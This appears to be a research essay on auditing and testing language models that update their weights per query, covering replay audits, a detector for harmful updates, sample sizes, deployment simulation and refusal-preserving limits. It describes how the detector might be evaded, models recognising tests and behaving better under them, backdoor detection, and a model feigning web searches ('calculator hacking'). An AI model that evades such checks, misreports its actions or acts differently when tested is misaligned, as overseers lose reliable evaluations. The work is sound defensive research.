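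Random checks find widespread faults more easily than rare ones. Replaying 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of hitting a single bad step and a 41% chance of hitting at least one of ten. An auditor who replayed 300 of a day's million updates would have a 3% chance of hitting a fault that affected one query in 10,000. Xia and colleagues also tried concentrating the checks on steps with unusual losses or unusually large updates. Compared with choosing steps at random, this cut the time for an audit by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but lengthened it by 38% in a test with skipped updates, which mostly looked ordinary.

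Old records can also become easier to check. *Hawkeye* (2026) uses an ordinary processor to reproduce the exact result of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA GPU, provided the auditor knows which GPU did the original work. The recipe should therefore name the GPU, which adds a few bytes.

Other systems make text generation repeatable. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses only integers, so outputs match bit for bit across hardware. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates text at normal speed, replays short windows of it under fixed conditions, and sends each window to the user only after checking it. Both methods would also have to cover the weight update before an auditor could replay a whole adapted query.

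When exact replay fails, an auditor can still test whether an answer plausibly came from the claimed weights. The method in *DiFR* (2025) runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and compares its choices with the tokens the provider sent. The seed largely fixes which token the model should pick, so rounding noise causes few mismatches and a different model causes many. The method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It has not been tested on distinguishing θ′ from θ after one small gradient step, and a small enough update might look like noise. The check takes fairly little compute, because a model typically processes existing text 3 to 10 times faster than it writes new text, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

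### Records that the provider ought to delete

The tenant's recipe includes the lease, with names, an address and perhaps bank details. Privacy law often gives people a right to have such data deleted, and many providers promise to delete conversations after a set period. Once the provider deletes the lease, it can't replay the update.

Deleting the lease but keeping the adapter trained on it only partly protects privacy, because an adapter can reveal what it learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on sets of 100 invented news stories, each set about a single event, and then used a second adapter to make the model state the headline the stories were based on. The headlines from two small models scored 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy, although the original headlines never appeared in the stories. An adapter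 trained for a few steps on one lease would probably reveal less, but a provider couldn't safely treat it as anonymous.

Another option is to keep only hashes of the text, as the hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does by default for every prompt and response. The tenant still has the lease and could resend it, and the provider would check the file's hash against the log and replay the update. The file would have to be identical, since a new scan of the same lease would have a different hash. Replaying the update also depends on the user's cooperation, and a user who got dangerous instructions and hurt someone with them would have little reason to hand over the prompt.

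Hashes of short texts aren't fully private, because someone could hash likely prompts until one matched. Xia and colleagues prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it. But their auditor still has to see the data and the model's states to replay a step. They note that cryptographic proofs can verify fine-tuning without revealing private data, but generating the proofs adds overhead.

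### Checking an update before the user sees the answer

Records help after an incident, while a check between the update and the answer could prevent one. Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector that compares θ with θ′ and never reads the user's data, so it avoids some of the privacy problem. It works in four steps:

1. The provider keeps a private list of 100 harmful questions, each paired with the beginning of a harmful answer.
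2. For each pair, the detector computes the answer's perplexity under θ and under θ′. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.
3. It subtracts the second perplexity from the first. A positive difference D means that the update made the harmful answer more likely.
4. It divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, and flags the update if the result exceeds a threshold.

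The score is

d = D̄ / s

where D̄ is the average and s the standard deviation. If the perplexities of three harmful answers fell by 20, 30 and 10, D̄ would be 20, s would be 10 and d would be 2. If the changes were 5, −5 and 3, d would be about 0.2. Falls of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 would also give a score of 2, so the detector measures how consistently an update favours harmful answers and not how strongly.

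Antonelli and colleagues tested the detector on four models, after five training steps on either harmful or harmless examples. They used half of the updates to choose a threshold for each model and the other half to test the detector. The thresholds ranged from 0.56 for Llama3 8B to 0.91 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The detector caught every update on harmful data and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. Each model had 49 harmful and 50 harmless test updates, so 2% is one false alarm, and a detector that misses 5% of harmful updates on average could have caught all 49 by chance.

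The harmful updates in this test came from data chosen to weaken refusals. It is unknown how well the detector catches the milder damage from training on an ordinary request, which matters more for most users. The thresholds also come from five-step updates, so a provider that changed its learning rate or number of steps would have to recalibrate them.

False alarms would be common. If one update in 1,000 were harmful, a million updates would include 1,000 harmful ones, and a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 20,000 harmless ones as well. About 95% of the flagged updates would be harmless. But the provider could discard a flagged update and answer from the base model, with the lease in the prompt as usual, instead of refusing the user. After a false alarm, the user would lose only whatever the update would have added.

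The detector's main weakness is that it relies on a secret list of questions. Antonelli and colleagues expect that someone who knew or guessed the list could probably evade the detector. They took their harmful questions from JailbreakBench, which is public, so a real provider would need to write new ones. The list also covers only harmful requests, so the detector would miss an update that made the model worse at tenancy law.

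Even so, the scores would be worth keeping. They take a few bytes each and contain almost nothing about the user, so a provider could keep them after deleting the text. If someone found a bad answer, the provider could look for other updates with similar scores.

### The time available

The detector needs two extra passes over its test texts, which are 200 question-answer pairs, including 100 harmless maths questions for comparison. At about 50 tokens per pair, each pass covers 10,000 tokens. The provider can run the pass for θ once and save the results, which leaves one pass per query. That pass adds little work to the tenant's query, where five training steps on a 25,000-token lease already process 125,000 tokens forwards and backwards. For a fifty-token question, the check takes far more computing than the update, about as much as writing 1,000 to 3,000 tokens of answer. The texts are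 short and can run in parallel, so the user might hardly notice the delay, but the provider would notice the extra computing. A server could also start writing the answer during the check and hold it back until the check finished, much as LLM-42 does.

Methods that read the adapter's weights without running the model are probably the fastest. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses statistics of the weights to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The method separated clean from tampered adapters perfectly in tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites evidence that such detectors do worse on kinds of tampering they weren't built for. An adapter with an accidental side effect from a lease may be even less like the examples used to build them.

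Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about another network's raw weights. Its training covered only harmless defects, yet it caught 94% of networks with one type of backdoor, though it also flagged 20% of clean ones. The networks had about 2,000 weights each, and the method becomes impractical beyond a few million. The 34 MB adapter has 16.8 million weights, so the method isn't yet an option for per-query adapters.

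Weights could also help a provider find other affected users. The same LoRA update can be written as many different pairs of thin matrices, so *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) first converts each update to a standard form and then to a compact summary. It uses these summaries to predict what an adapter does and to retrieve adapters from a collection. A provider that kept such summaries could search them for adapters resembling the tenant's.

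It takes longer to compare the model's internal activity before and after the update, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* does. The method averages the difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and translates the result into words. With these clues, an AI agent identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. Processing those 50,000 tokens might just fit into the time available for a long document, but the agent's investigation would not. The traces also faded when the training used fewer examples or mixed in unrelated text. A single lease is about as narrow as training data can be, but a few training steps on it may leave only faint traces.

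A provider also needs this less than an outside auditor does, because it already knows that the adapter learned from a lease and wants to know what else changed. In the same study, the activity differences alone revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six models that had become broadly misaligned.

The remaining approach is to make the updated model describe what it has learned, which Goel and colleagues do with a second adapter. Their adapter trained to report hidden topics was useless for news stories, and vice versa. Another, trained to report the trigger for a hidden behaviour, failed in all 100 tests. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on a much wider range of behaviours. An agent using it found the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts on AuditBench, a set of 56 deliberately altered models, compared with 53% for the next-best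 tool.

Training an introspection adapter takes hundreds of specially altered models, but asking the trained adapter one question takes about as long as writing a short reply, so an audit could fit into a query. However, Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter tends to invent behaviours when a model has none of the kinds it was trained on, especially with the unaltered base model. A model updated with two training steps on a lease is very close to the base model, so these reports may be least reliable for per-query updates.

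Of these methods, the likelihood-shift detector has the best evidence that it could run while a user waits, though weight statistics might be faster. Slower methods could run overnight if the provider kept each adapter for a day, which would take 34 TB of reusable space. Keeping only the 2% or so that the detector flagged for longer would add about 0.7 TB a day, so the provider could store them for months. But the detector probably wouldn't flag the tenant's adapter, because bad advice about locks wouldn't make answers to harmful requests any more likely.

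## Testing the adaptation procedure

The likelihood-shift detector checks one adapter while a user waits, and it looks only for a weakened ability to refuse. Before launch, a provider needs to know how often its updates will make a safe model unsafe. It can test the procedure that produces the adapted models on a sample of the data and settings it will encounter. Testing every adapted model in full would also show this, but a test with 100 harmful requests and ten answers to each would require generating 1,000 answers for every answer the user sees.

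### What the test covers

A snapshot evaluation tests one fixed set of weights, normally θ, as a stand-in for the deployed model. A procedure evaluation tests the models that T produces from θ across the adaptation data and settings that the service permits. It can support a claim such as "when the data come from ordinary traffic and the settings stay within the permitted range, at most 1% of adapted models are faulty". The tester has to define "faulty" in advance, for example as having a harmful-answer rate at least five percentage points above the base model's.

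The adaptation procedure T includes the gradient steps and any code that selects the training text, counts votes or caches adapters. Changing the few lines that extract answers in a majority-vote system therefore creates a new procedure, which needs a new test.

The amount of testing needed depends on the range of inputs and training settings the server allows. A test on forty-page leases provides little evidence about a server that also accepts 1,000-page manuals. A service like Tinker, where customers choose the training settings, has far more to test than a service that uses one setting for everyone.

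### Running the test

A procedure evaluation could go like this:

1. Sample adaptation inputs from the traffic that the service expects, such as leases, code, essays and ordinary chats.
2. Run the update on each input exactly as the server would, and log every update that finishes before the answer.
3. Give each adapted model harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and some ordinary tasks. Give the base model the same tests, with the same document in its prompt.
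4. Repeat this for different numbers of steps and learning rates, up to the limits that the server allows.
5. Report the average across adapted models and the worst results, next to the base model's.

Without the log in step 2, a tester could switch updating on and still never test an update. Zhao and colleagues compared 24 update schedules for a model with 760 million weights that updates its memory about once every 16 tokens. On inputs shorter than 16 tokens, all 24 were identical because no update had happened yet, and they were all distinct only from 64 tokens on. In-Place TTT, the fast-weight design, worked best with chunks of 512 tokens or more. With chunks that long, it would read a one-sentence harmful request and write the first few hundred tokens of its answer with the weights the developer shipped. The standard lists of harmful requests consist of such sentences, so a tester needs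 to put a long document before each request.

Testing only the extremes of the permitted settings can also miss safety problems. In the prompt-only experiment by Antonelli and colleagues, Llama3 8B with an adapter became less safe after two or five steps but not after one or ten, so a tester who checked only one and ten steps would have missed the decline.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of test requests. Gemma 7B took one training step on each harmful request, with all its weights free to change. Its any-of-ten rate rose from 10% to 18% on AdvBench, from 3% to 22% on JailbreakBench, and from 6% to 75% on the 48 requests about drugs and weapons.

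The base model in step 3 is the control. If it fails just as often with the lease in its prompt, the failures come from the lease rather than the update.

### How many adapted models to test

If a share p of adapted models is faulty, a random sample of n contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who finds no faults can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5%. The upper bound is

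p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Adapted models tested, with no faults | 95% upper bound on the faulty share | Faulty models the bound still allows in a million updates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 630,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A single fault among 300 models would raise the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The table includes a row for three models because researchers often train only a few models for each method they study. For example, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained each configuration with three random seeds and tested every resulting model on 72 tasks. This is a sensible way to compare average scores between methods, but three good training runs provide almost no evidence about how often a run goes badly wrong.

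Adaptation inputs and test requests both vary, and a large sample of one doesn't make up for a small sample of the other. Suppose that 2% of documents ruin a model's refusals. Suppose also that 2% of harmful requests hit a weak spot, so that every adapted model answers them. A tester who can afford 30,000 pairs of a document and a request could divide them in several ways:

| Documents × requests | Chance of missing every damaging document | Chance of missing every weak spot |
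|---|---|---|
| 10 × 3,000 | 82% | Under 0.1% |
| 300 × 100 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 3,000 × 10 | Under 0.1% | 82% |

All three designs produce the same number of answers, so a total such as "30,000 tests" would not show how they differ. Antonelli and colleagues used 50 requests in their main test. Each update trained on the request the model was about to answer, so the test had 50 adaptation inputs.

Random sampling also misses rare kinds of input. If one upload in 1,000 is a pharmacist's set of answered questions about overdoses, a random sample of 300 uploads has a 74% chance of containing none. The tester can deliberately include 100 such uploads and then give the group a combined weight of one in 1,000 when calculating the average. The tester should treat unusual documents the same way, because Guan and colleagues found that outliers did far more damage than typical examples.

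An average harmful-answer rate of 1% could mean that every adapted model gives a harmful answer once in 100 requests, or that one model in 50 gives harmful answers half the time and the others never do. In the second case, the provider could look for the few documents that produce faulty models, so test reports should include the share of faulty models and the results of the worst ones.

Picking the highest of several noisy measurements exaggerates the worst result. Suppose a tester tries four step counts at three learning rates, with 50 requests for each of the 12 combinations, and the true rate is 4% for all of them. The highest of the 12 measured rates will average about 9%. To correct for this, the tester can find the worst combination with one sample and measure it again with a new one.

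### What it would cost

A rough estimate for the tenant's service starts from a 25,000-token lease and five training steps, or 125,000 tokens of training per update. With 300 documents, 100 harmful requests and ten answers to each, the adapted models write 300,000 answers. If an answer has 300 tokens and two automated judges each read about 600 tokens per answer, the total comes to 490 million tokens:

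- 37.5 million for the updates
- 90 million for the answers
- 360 million for the judges

At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that is about $490 per setting and $5,900 for 12 settings.

This assumes that the server trains on the document and then receives the harmful request separately. But the tenant's server trains on the whole prompt, including the question, so each pair of document and request needs its own update, which makes 30,000 updates per setting. The model must also read each lease when it answers, so 12 settings would cost about $60,000. Pairing each document with ten random requests instead of all 100 brings the cost back to roughly $6,000, and each request is still paired with about 30 documents.

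A large model may cost ten times as much per token, and the provider has to repeat the test whenever θ or T changes, but these are ordinary expenses for a company that serves a million queries a day. Finding realistic documents may be harder than paying for the computation.

### Broken answers that look harmful

An automated judge may count an overtrained model's gibberish as harmful. Antonelli and colleagues mixed 50 broken answers into a benchmark of 300 labelled ones, and their judge, Llama3 70B, misclassified all 50 as harmful. Broken answers often open with an agreeable phrase that the model learned during the update, and the judge seems to have based its classifications on those openings.

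The researchers tried two checks on whether an answer has any real content. One uses fixed rules to catch repeated text, echoes of the prompt, a very small vocabulary and abnormally long words. It caught 45 of the 50, missing five neatly numbered lists of steps that had blank placeholders instead of content.

The other check asks a language model whether the answer is coherent and substantive. It caught all 50 broken answers, but the first version also rejected some genuine answers as broken because the benchmark cuts every answer off at 150 tokens. As a result, the number of harmful answers that the system missed rose from 6 to 26. Once the instructions mentioned the cut-off, the check still caught all 50, and the number of missed harmful answers fell back to 6.

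Even then, the judge wrongly rated 21 of the original harmless answers as harmful. Those answers were probably harder to judge than plain refusals, but small error rates matter in a large test. A judge that is wrong about one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag about 300 of 300,000. A tester could not report zero faults without having people read the flagged answers, which is manageable for a few hundred.

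Simpler measures are more likely to count gibberish as harmful. One of the two measures that Wang and colleagues use counts every answer as harmful unless it triggers a refusal detector, so gibberish counts as harmful because it contains no refusal. Their other measure, a harmfulness score from a judge model, doesn't have this flaw.

Counting broken answers as safe, as Antonelli and colleagues do, creates the opposite problem, because a procedure that badly damages the model can then get an excellent safety score. Suppose 2% of an adapted model's answers are harmful, 30% are broken and 68% are harmless and coherent. It has the same harmful-answer rate as a model with 2% harmful answers and no broken ones, although almost nobody would want to use the adapted model. Reporting the harmful, broken and harmless shares separately avoids both problems.

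A judge can also be unreliable if it helped train the model it is judging. If T uses a reward model to score answers during the update, the adapted model may learn that reward model's quirks, and a test with the same reward model would miss this. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* used two judges and always tested a model with the one that had not supplied its training data.

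### When updates accumulate

If a server resets after each answer, every test starts from θ and covers a few steps. If the server keeps its updates, the order of the earlier queries also matters. For example, a toy model might predict y as w times x, where its only weight w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. A step on the example x = 1, y = 2 changes w to 0.9w + 0.2, and a step on x = 2, y = 0 changes it to 0.6w. Taking the steps in that order gives w = 0.12, while the reverse order gives w = 0.2.

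Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of updates of each kind determines the final state only if their order never matters, which is rarely true of gradient steps. They tested their model of 760 million weights with 24 schedules that made the same number of updates but differed in which layers updated most often. Accuracy at finding one fact in a long text ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%.

They also recommend testing three things separately: whether the model learned the new material, whether it still remembers it later, and whether unrelated behaviour stayed the same. All six LoRA settings they selected for one test passed on learning, but none passed on memory or unrelated behaviour. An older editing method, ROME, retained its edits in all 13 configurations tested but changed unrelated behaviour in every one. These tests covered facts, not refusals. But when a model learns from a lease,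 its refusals are unrelated behaviour too, so a provider that checks only whether the update worked could miss similar damage to them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two tools for systems that keep learning. The first is a sandbox in which evaluators put many copies of a system through long series of interactions. The evaluators can write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the system, or let the system choose its next task. At regular intervals they pause the learning and run ordinary tests to chart each copy's trajectory, which is how its abilities and tendencies change over time.

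The other tool is a monitor that uses the system's current state and upcoming inputs to predict how the system will behave after learning from those inputs. The sandbox supplies its training data, since every run records a state, the inputs that followed and the test results afterwards. A good monitor would also report its uncertainty and warn when a system is becoming harder to predict.

If the provider kept a personal adapter for each account, it could simulate 300 tenants over 200 queries each and test each tenant's model every 20 queries. That gives 3,000 test sessions, but the sample size for an upper bound on the share of faulty tenants is still 300, because the ten sessions for one tenant share a history. If the tests found no faults, the provider could say that at most about 1% of tenants would end up with a faulty model within 200 queries.

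Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two possible obstacles, both taken from the study of dynamical systems such as the weather. One is sensitivity to small differences. Suppose two copies of a model differ by one part in ten million, about the same as the difference between the scores from two kinds of GPU in an earlier example, and the difference doubles every ten updates. After about 230 updates, it is as large as the values being compared. Starting with a difference 1,000 times smaller delays this by only about 100 updates. A monitor with the exact update rule could therefore still fail to predict one user's model far ahead.

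The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. In the simplified majority-vote example, the model drifted towards either always refusing or always complying, depending on its starting refusal rate. If every copy in a sandbox started at 60% refusals, testers would see the system become safer with use and would have no evidence that it could also drift towards always complying.

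One pair of diverging runs is enough to demonstrate sensitivity, and one run that ends somewhere new is enough to reveal another end state. Ruling out both problems would require knowing every possible history. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no measurements of either problem in real language models and consider the severity of both an open empirical question.

I think the obstacles make forecasts for individual users less reliable, more than they do estimates for all users together. If 1% of ordinary histories led to a bad end state, 300 simulated histories would have a 95% chance of including at least one, however chaotic the system was. This assumes the simulated histories resemble real ones.

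### Simulating a launch with the updating on

To test a new model on realistic inputs before launch, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed and count how often the known kinds occur. After the launch, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to check how well the test predicted the model's behaviour.

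The test covered about 1.3 million conversations from four launches in the GPT-5 series. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, assuming no change from the previous model did about as well overall. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

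OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

The method could run with per-query updates switched on, because each sampled conversation already contains the text that the server would have trained on. The provider would run the adaptation procedure T on that text, generate one reply with the updated weights θ′ and another with the original weights θ, and compare them. Most of the large errors in the original study came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and switching the updates off would add an error of the same kind.

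Three details of the present setup would get in the way:

- The study excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons. If the tenant had uploaded the lease as a file, the sample would not contain that conversation, and documents like it are where updates have the most to learn from.
- OpenAI removes personal details before using the data, so the update would train on slightly different text from the original.
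- It also removes the identifiers that link conversations to accounts. This doesn't matter if the server resets after each answer, but it makes it impossible to reconstruct what a personal adapter had learned over the past year.

Replaying a single reply is also a weaker test when updates last a whole conversation. The earlier replies in the sample came from the old model, so the simulation can train on them but can't show how an adapted model would have changed the conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but their models had fixed weights.

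A simulation needs far more conversations than a test built around harmful requests. GPT-5.4 gave replies that helped with non-violent wrongdoing in about 11 of every 100,000 conversations, so a simulation of 300 would almost certainly find none, with the updating on or off. With 100,000 conversations, a provider could probably detect a doubling of that rate. Even a million conversations would usually be too few to find something that happens once in ten million.

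Outside researchers could do a version of this by running an update procedure for an open model on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

Realistic conversations also reveal faults that a list of harmful requests would miss. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began talking about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. A persistent update might have side effects that are just as odd but more serious.

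### Objections

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that output filters will still help with clearly harmful text, but that a system that keeps learning may develop abilities or tendencies that the filters miss or catch too late. They are responding to the view that filters are enough because an update to the model leaves them unchanged. A provider can check this by running the sampled adapted models with the filters on and off. If almost nothing harmful gets through with the filters on, the provider can reasonably say so of the whole system. That claim wouldn't cover bad advice about changing locks, which a harm filter is unlikely to stop.

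Another objection is that developers already fine-tune their models on purpose to find out how dangerous they could become. These tests are good evidence about the most serious capabilities. If a version tuned for weeks to maximize its biology skills still can't help much with a weapon, two training steps on a user's lease are very unlikely to change that. But the tests don't measure how often ordinary use produces a model that has stopped refusing or gives worse legal advice.

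The sample size a provider needs doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Testing 300 randomly chosen documents gives the same 1% bound whether the service will receive 100,000 documents or a billion, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more people in a larger country. The result may stop holding if the documents change. People may upload different things once they know that the service learns from them, so a provider should draw a new sample regularly. Random sampling also doesn't measure the risk from users who choose adaptation data to cause harm, so a provider has to test for that separately.

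The last objection is that a system that learns from everything will learn from its tests. If the updates are temporary, the reset erases what the system learned. If they persist, the evaluators can copy the system, test the copy and delete it. Pausing all learning, as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest, would be a mistake if the system also updates its weights for each query, because the evaluators would then be testing it without the update that every real user gets. The copy should update as usual for each test question and then return to its saved state. The provider also has to keep the test transcripts out of the training data for its next model.

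Deleting the copy doesn't help if the model can recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated ones. A model that keeps learning could start to behave better whenever a prompt looks like a test, as Barez's imaginary coding assistant did. Prompts taken from real conversations would give it far fewer clues that it is being tested.

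## Limiting updates so that earlier tests still count

A provider that tests its adaptation procedure has to repeat the tests whenever θ, T or the traffic changes. It could instead limit the updates so tightly that the tests of θ still count for every θ′.

The simplest limit is a cap on how far each weight may move, but a small change in weights can sometimes cause a large change in behaviour. If each weight in the two-weight example may move by 0.1, model A's output for x = 1 stays between 0.81 and 1.21, but model B's can fall to 0 or reach 2.02. A cap can also become too loose as a model learns. Guo and colleagues, who traced how harmless training overrides refusals, measured how sharply refusals respond to the most damaging small change in the weights. In the last layer's final MLP matrix, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after training on 100 harmless examples, compared with 1.2-fold for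 a science quiz. If a provider keeps its updates, a cap that was safe for the first update may not be safe for the second.

### A region with a proof

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate a region around the current weights in which every possible model meets a chosen requirement, such as 90% accuracy on a task the model already knows. The update can then use any data and any training method, because the proof covers every model in the region. If the update pushes a weight out of the region, the system moves that weight back to the edge.

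In practice the region is a box, with an interval for each weight. To check a box, the method passes intervals through the network. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and that interval goes on to the next layer. At the output, the method counts an answer as correct only if the lowest possible score of the right label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label. One check takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary run. An optimiser then searches for the largest box that passes, because a larger box leaves the model more room to learn.

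The requirement must hold for new inputs as well as the examples used in the check, so the method subtracts a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points of accuracy.

So far the proofs cover only small networks. The largest one that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified in full recognises handwritten digits and has two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For large language models, they froze the model and certified only a small classifier on top, which sorted text into hateful and not hateful or judged its sentiment. They certified accuracy on an earlier classification task, not refusals, though they suggest preserving alignment as a future use.

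Depth is the main obstacle because the range of possible outputs can widen with each layer. If an input of 1 passes through a chain of ten weights, each between 0.9 and 1.1, the output can be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.59. In wide networks, the method also overstates the range because it allows every unit to take its worst value at once, even if no single choice of weights would produce that result. A chatbot has dozens of layers and writes its refusals over many tokens, so a useful certificate for them seems far off.

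The limit can also block most of the learning. In one test, a digit classifier was trained on one pair of digits and then, inside its certified box, on a second pair. Its accuracy on the second pair was only 20%. Using some data from the second pair to decide where the box should be wide raised accuracy to 73%, though it varied a lot between runs. Without such data, the best result was 39%. A provider that knew its users would upload leases could shape the box in the same way.

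### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

*In-Cell Learning* also keeps each weight in an interval, but takes the interval from the compressed file. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scale shared across a block of weights. If neighbouring levels stand for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the file stores every value between 0.25 and 0.35 as 0.3, and that range is the weight's cell. The method adds a learned offset to each weight and keeps the result inside the cell, so compressing the updated model again gives exactly the same file.

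The offset equals the room in the cell multiplied by a function, tanh, whose value always lies between −1 and 1. No gradient step can therefore push a weight out, however large the step is. This is the one link that the paper proves in a chain of eight. Six others rest on measurements:

- Some models inside the cells work well.
- The file really does stay the same, which the researchers checked on 6.9 billion weights after each of six updates.
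- The cells have room for new knowledge, and models took in 83% to 99% of a set of real facts.
- The model can use these facts, for example by combining two that it learned separately.
- A test before training can partly predict how much will fit.
- Compressing the updated model into a new file makes room again when the cells fill up.

The paper leaves open whether a model can repeat this cycle indefinitely. In practice, the proved link also requires the computer to store the updated weights precisely enough. In each of two long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update.

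None of the eight links concerns refusals. The paper claims that anyone can recover the released model exactly by removing the offsets, but it explicitly doesn't claim that tests of the released model apply to the updated one. In one experiment, the researchers forced the weights from a failed training run back into their cells. Every weight was then within its limits, yet the model's perplexity was 2.1 million, worse than picking tokens at random. The intact model's perplexity was between about 11 and 29, depending on the text.

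A LoRA adapter that the server keeps separate from the frozen model also leaves the released file unchanged, and the tenant's server returns to θ after each answer. For temporary updates, the method therefore adds only the limit on each weight. In all 16 runs that had trained normally, applying this limit by forcing an adapter's changes into the cells reduced the damage to the model's performance on unrelated text.

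Limiting updates slows learning. The researchers taught an 8-billion-weight model six tasks in a row, repeating earlier material and making a new compressed file after every second task. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had initially learned on each earlier task, but its recall of newly taught material fell from 76% on the first task to 38% on the last. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, dropped by 13.7 points, 8.2 of them after the first task.

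### Protecting the weights that carry refusals

Another approach is to find the parts of the network that refusals depend on and keep updates from changing them. One way is to freeze the chosen weights. Another is projection, which removes the part of an update that points in a protected direction. For example, if the first coordinate is protected, an update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

A well-known version, SafeLoRA, compares a model's weights before and after alignment training and uses the difference to estimate safe directions. It adjusts the parts of an adapter that point too far from these directions. It needs no training data, so a provider could apply it to each adapter as soon as the update finishes. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured how much accuracy this loses. The table gives some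 of their results in per cent. "Gain kept" is the share of the improvement from ordinary LoRA training that remains after SafeLoRA.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | After LoRA | After SafeLoRA | Gain kept | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, science | 26.1 | 55.4 | 46.3 | 69 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama 8B, maths | 45.9 | 68.5 | 49.7 | 17 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
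| Llama 8B, science | 48.1 | 74.1 | 67.7 | 76 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 4B, maths | 57.7 | 72.8 | 78.1 | 135 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 8B, science | 23.7 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 82 | 5.7 | 6.6 |

The researchers picked the most accurate LoRA version and the least harmful SafeLoRA version from many training runs, which overstates both SafeLoRA's safety and the accuracy it loses. On maths with Llama 8B, a different SafeLoRA version kept 97% of the accuracy gain, and 3.2% of its answers were harmful. Most of the lost accuracy in that row therefore came with a drop of less than one percentage point in harmful answers. For Qwen 8B, SafeLoRA reduced accuracy without improving safety.

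Freezing weights has a similar trade-off because it limits how much a model can adapt (*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, 2025). It is also hard to know which weights to freeze, because a refusal can depend slightly on each of very many weights. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 2 7B and then sent it harmful requests, most of them reworded to get past refusals. The model failed to refuse 54% of them. Freezing the 10% of weights that seemed most important for safety lowered this to 34%, and freezing half of the weights lowered it to 18%.

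The paper's own method, WSR-Tune, first rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates derived from the model's internal activity while it processes refusals. In these coordinates, refusals depend on fewer numbers. Freezing 10% of the numbers brought the rate down to 15%. A provider could compute the coordinates and choose the frozen part once for θ, then reuse both for every query.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, froze whole layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, these were the first 18 of 32, where copying in the undamaged model's activity could restore refusals. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, as could happen by accident, the model learned its task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before training. With 15% harmful examples, it refused only 8% to 14%. When the data were chosen to remove refusals, the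 freeze failed on all six models because the damage moved to the layers that could still change.

Guo and colleagues also studied Llama 3.1 8B, but they found the fragile part in the last layers, which this freeze does not cover. Some per-query methods update exactly those layers. Protecting them might remove much of the methods' benefit, though nobody seems to have measured this.

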